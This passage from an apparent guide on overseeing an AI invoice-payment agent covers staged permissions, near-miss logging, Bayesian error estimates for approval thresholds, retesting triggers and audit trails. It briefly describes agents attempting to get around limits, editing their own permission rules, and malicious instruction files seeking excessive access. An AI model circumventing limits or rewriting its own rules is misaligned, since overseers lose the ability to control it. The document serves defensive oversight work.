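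Nobody has measured whether experienced users stop more harmful actions, so the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Probably each is true of some users, and sometimes both are true of the same one. The broad rules are the stronger sign of a problem. After 500 sessions, a programmer may have good reason to trust an agent's edits, but those sessions are little evidence of what it would do with permission to run anything.

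The programmers' approach would also work badly for invoices. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before release. A clerk who watches the invoice agent can interrupt it, but recovering a payment is hard once it has left the bank.

### Widening and narrowing in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. IMDA's framework distinguishes four levels of human involvement that can serve as stages. For the invoice agent, they could look like this, with illustrative conditions for moving on:

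| Level | What the agent may do | Condition for the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Draft payments that a clerk enters | No errors in a fixed set of 300 drafts |
| Agent and human collaborate | Submit payments, each of which needs approval | At most one error in the next 500 |
| Agent operates, human approves | Make small payments after the overnight hold, with approval for large ones | None for large payments, which stay at this level |
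| Agent operates, human observes | Read invoices and match them to orders, with spot checks afterwards | |

Permission levels can differ by action, so an operator can let an agent read invoices on its own before letting it make payments.

During each stage the department should log refusals and near misses. A near miss is a harmful action that was stopped in time, such as a wrong payment that the payment software rejected or a clerk cancelled during the overnight hold. These count as errors by the agent. If the department counted only lost money, an agent whose clerk stops three wrong payments a month would appear to make no errors, and the department might remove the clerk's check.

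Refusals of correct actions also show where a limit is too tight. OpenAI uses its Codex logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks the agent or asks for approval. If the same harmless request keeps coming up, an administrator can allow just that request before frustrated users write a much broader rule.

The department should set the conditions for widening an agent's permissions before it sees the results. If it instead waits for an impressive streak, such as 100 correct payments in a row, nearly any agent would pass eventually. An agent that gets 1% of payments wrong would produce that streak after only 173 payments on average.

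Narrowing an agent's permissions should need much less evidence than widening them. One attempt to get around a limit is enough reason to require approval for every payment while somebody investigates. At three minutes per review, the extra approvals would take a clerk about nine hours a week and cost about €370, which is little compared with a single large loss.

Every rule should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. OpenAI's rules for its own staff already include a written reason, such as that a command only inspects a proposed code change. When a rule expires, the agent should go back to asking for approval, so that work can continue while the owner decides whether to renew the rule.

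A deployer can find unnecessary permissions by removing them one at a time and checking whether the agent's task still needs them. *Aletheia* (2026) applies this method to the instruction files that coding agents read, where attackers can hide requests for excessive access. It runs the same task with all the permissions and again with one removed. It detected all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. The finance department could apply the method to stored invoices in a test copy of its systems. But a permission that the agent needs only for the annual accounts would look unnecessary in March, so the stored cases have to cover the whole year.

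A new prohibition may fail if an old permission overrides it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software around an agent's model, recommends testing whether an old "always allow" overrides a newer prohibition. It says every prohibition should take effect before any other setting, but acknowledges that its authors' own software does not yet do this. It also recommends trying to change the settings with a person's login and then with the agent's. Only the person should succeed, since an agent that can edit its own rules can undo any new restriction.

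### One update for the invoice agent

Suppose the technical staff propose raising the approval threshold from €900 to €1,200. The monthly spot checks cover only payments below €900, so two people carefully check 500 of the agent's payments between €900 and €1,200. They find one error.

A Beta distribution can describe what the department believes about the error rate. Beta(1, 1) is a starting point that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* payments with *e* errors, the belief becomes Beta(1 + *e*, 1 + *n* − *e*), and its mean is

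(1 + *e*) / (2 + *n*).

With 499 correct payments and one error, this gives Beta(2, 500) and a mean error rate of 2/502, or about 0.4%. That is twice the observed rate of 0.2%, because the starting belief counts as one extra error and one extra correct payment. With so few errors, the choice of starting belief still noticeably affects the estimate.

By the earlier cost formula, with a clerk who catches 60% of errors and a cost of €2.60 per review including wrong refusals, reviewing a €1,200 payment is worthwhile if more than

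€2.60 / (0.6 × €1,200) ≈ 0.36%

of such payments are wrong. The estimate of 0.4% is slightly above this, so the department keeps the €900 threshold. Further checks could change the decision:

| Payments checked | Errors | Mean error rate | 95% upper bound | Chance that the rate is below 0.36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.40% | 0.94% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.20% | 0.47% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.30% | 0.63% | 70% |

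If the department had decided in advance to raise the threshold only at a 95% chance, it would need about 1,310 checked payments with no second error. The calculation also assumes that the checkers find every error. If they find only 60% of them, the mean after 500 payments is closer to 0.7%.

### Why the estimate doesn't carry over

The formula uses only the number of errors and the number of payments, and it assumes that every payment is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose the department starts using building contractors, who bill in stages and let the customer hold back part of the price until the work is finished. None of the 500 payments was of this kind, so the agent might get every contractor's invoice wrong, but the estimate would still be 0.4% when the first one arrived.

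If contractors account for 5% of payments and the agent gets 10% of theirs wrong, the overall error rate rises to

0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.88%.

The department should therefore start a separate count for contractors at Beta(1, 1) and require approval for every payment to them. After 30 correct payments to contractors, the mean error rate would be 1/32, or about 3%, which is still far too high for the agent to pay them without approval.

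A new model version raises the same problem for every payment at once. It may read scans better but make mistakes with a discount that the old version handled correctly. A more capable model can do worse at a particular job. Yang and colleagues found that a stronger model in Codex's reviewer missed more unauthorised actions.

The old results are still some evidence, because the two versions probably have much in common. The department could count each old payment as a tenth of a new one, which gives Beta(1.1, 50.9) and a mean of 2.1%. But the old data don't show whether a tenth is the right weight. A better approach is to run both versions on the same stored invoices, examine every case where they differ, and then test the new version on fresh invoices as in the initial reliability tests.

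### When to retest

IMDA recommends a formal process for managing changes because a small change can have an outsized effect, especially in a complex system. For the invoice agent, these changes should trigger a new test:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions | Reliability on stored and fresh invoices, then the limits |
| New or altered tool | Every limit that the tool might get around |
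| New kind of supplier, currency or country | Reliability on a separate sample |
| Update to the agent's software or the accounting system | The permitted and forbidden test cases for each limit |
| New clerk or approval screen | The clerk's catch rate, with planted requests |

After a change, the agent should go back to an earlier stage for whatever the change affects, and stay there until it passes. For example, if the agent starts handling a new currency, only payments in that currency need approval, but if it switches to a new model, all payments do.

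A vendor may update a product without the deployer doing anything. The department should stay on one version where the vendor allows it, and otherwise record which version handled each invoice. Australian government guidance also recommends continuously monitoring authorisations and changes in the operating environment, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

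### Who authorised an action

After a wrong payment, the department needs to know who allowed it. A log that shows only "approved" isn't enough, because the approval may have come from a clerk that morning, a rule somebody wrote a year ago, or an automated reviewer.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can log each permission decision and its source. In an interactive session, the log shows whether the user clicked "yes" or chose "don't ask again". But later actions allowed by that saved rule appear only as "config", a label that also covers company policy, the current permission mode and tools that are always safe. An investigator can therefore see that nobody was asked, but not which of these allowed the action.

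Several settings determine whether the log is useful at all:

- The full text of commands is absent unless an administrator turns it on.
- The settings in a code project can switch off the log export unless the administrator's settings prevent it.
- When the agent works in a shared chat channel, it acts under the organisation's common identity, so the log's user fields don't reliably identify who asked for the work.
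- Labels can change between versions. Earlier versions recorded some technical failures as refusals by the user, so a fall in refusals after an update may not mean that users have become less strict.

Claude Code also logs changes to the permission mode, which helps explain why an action first needed approval and later ran without it.

For each payment, the finance department should be able to answer these questions:

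| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who gave the agent the task? | The name of the person, even if the agent uses a shared account |
| What allowed this payment? | The clerk's approval, the reviewer's decision, or the number and version of the rule |
| Who made that rule, and why? | A history of the rules with the author, date, reason and expiry date |
| What did the approver know? | A copy of the screen or of the information the reviewer received |
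| What did the agent actually do? | The exact payment, the bank's response, and the versions of the model and tools |

The agent must not be able to edit these records. They also contain bank details and possibly personal data, so the department has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

Suppose the department eventually raises the threshold to €1,200, and a wrong payment of €1,100 goes out a month later without approval. The payment record points to version 3 of the threshold rule. The rule history shows that the finance manager approved this version based on 1,310 checked payments, all to ordinary suppliers. If the wrong payment went to a building contractor, the department can see that the manager's evidence didn't cover contractors and that nobody had added the rule requiring approval for them.
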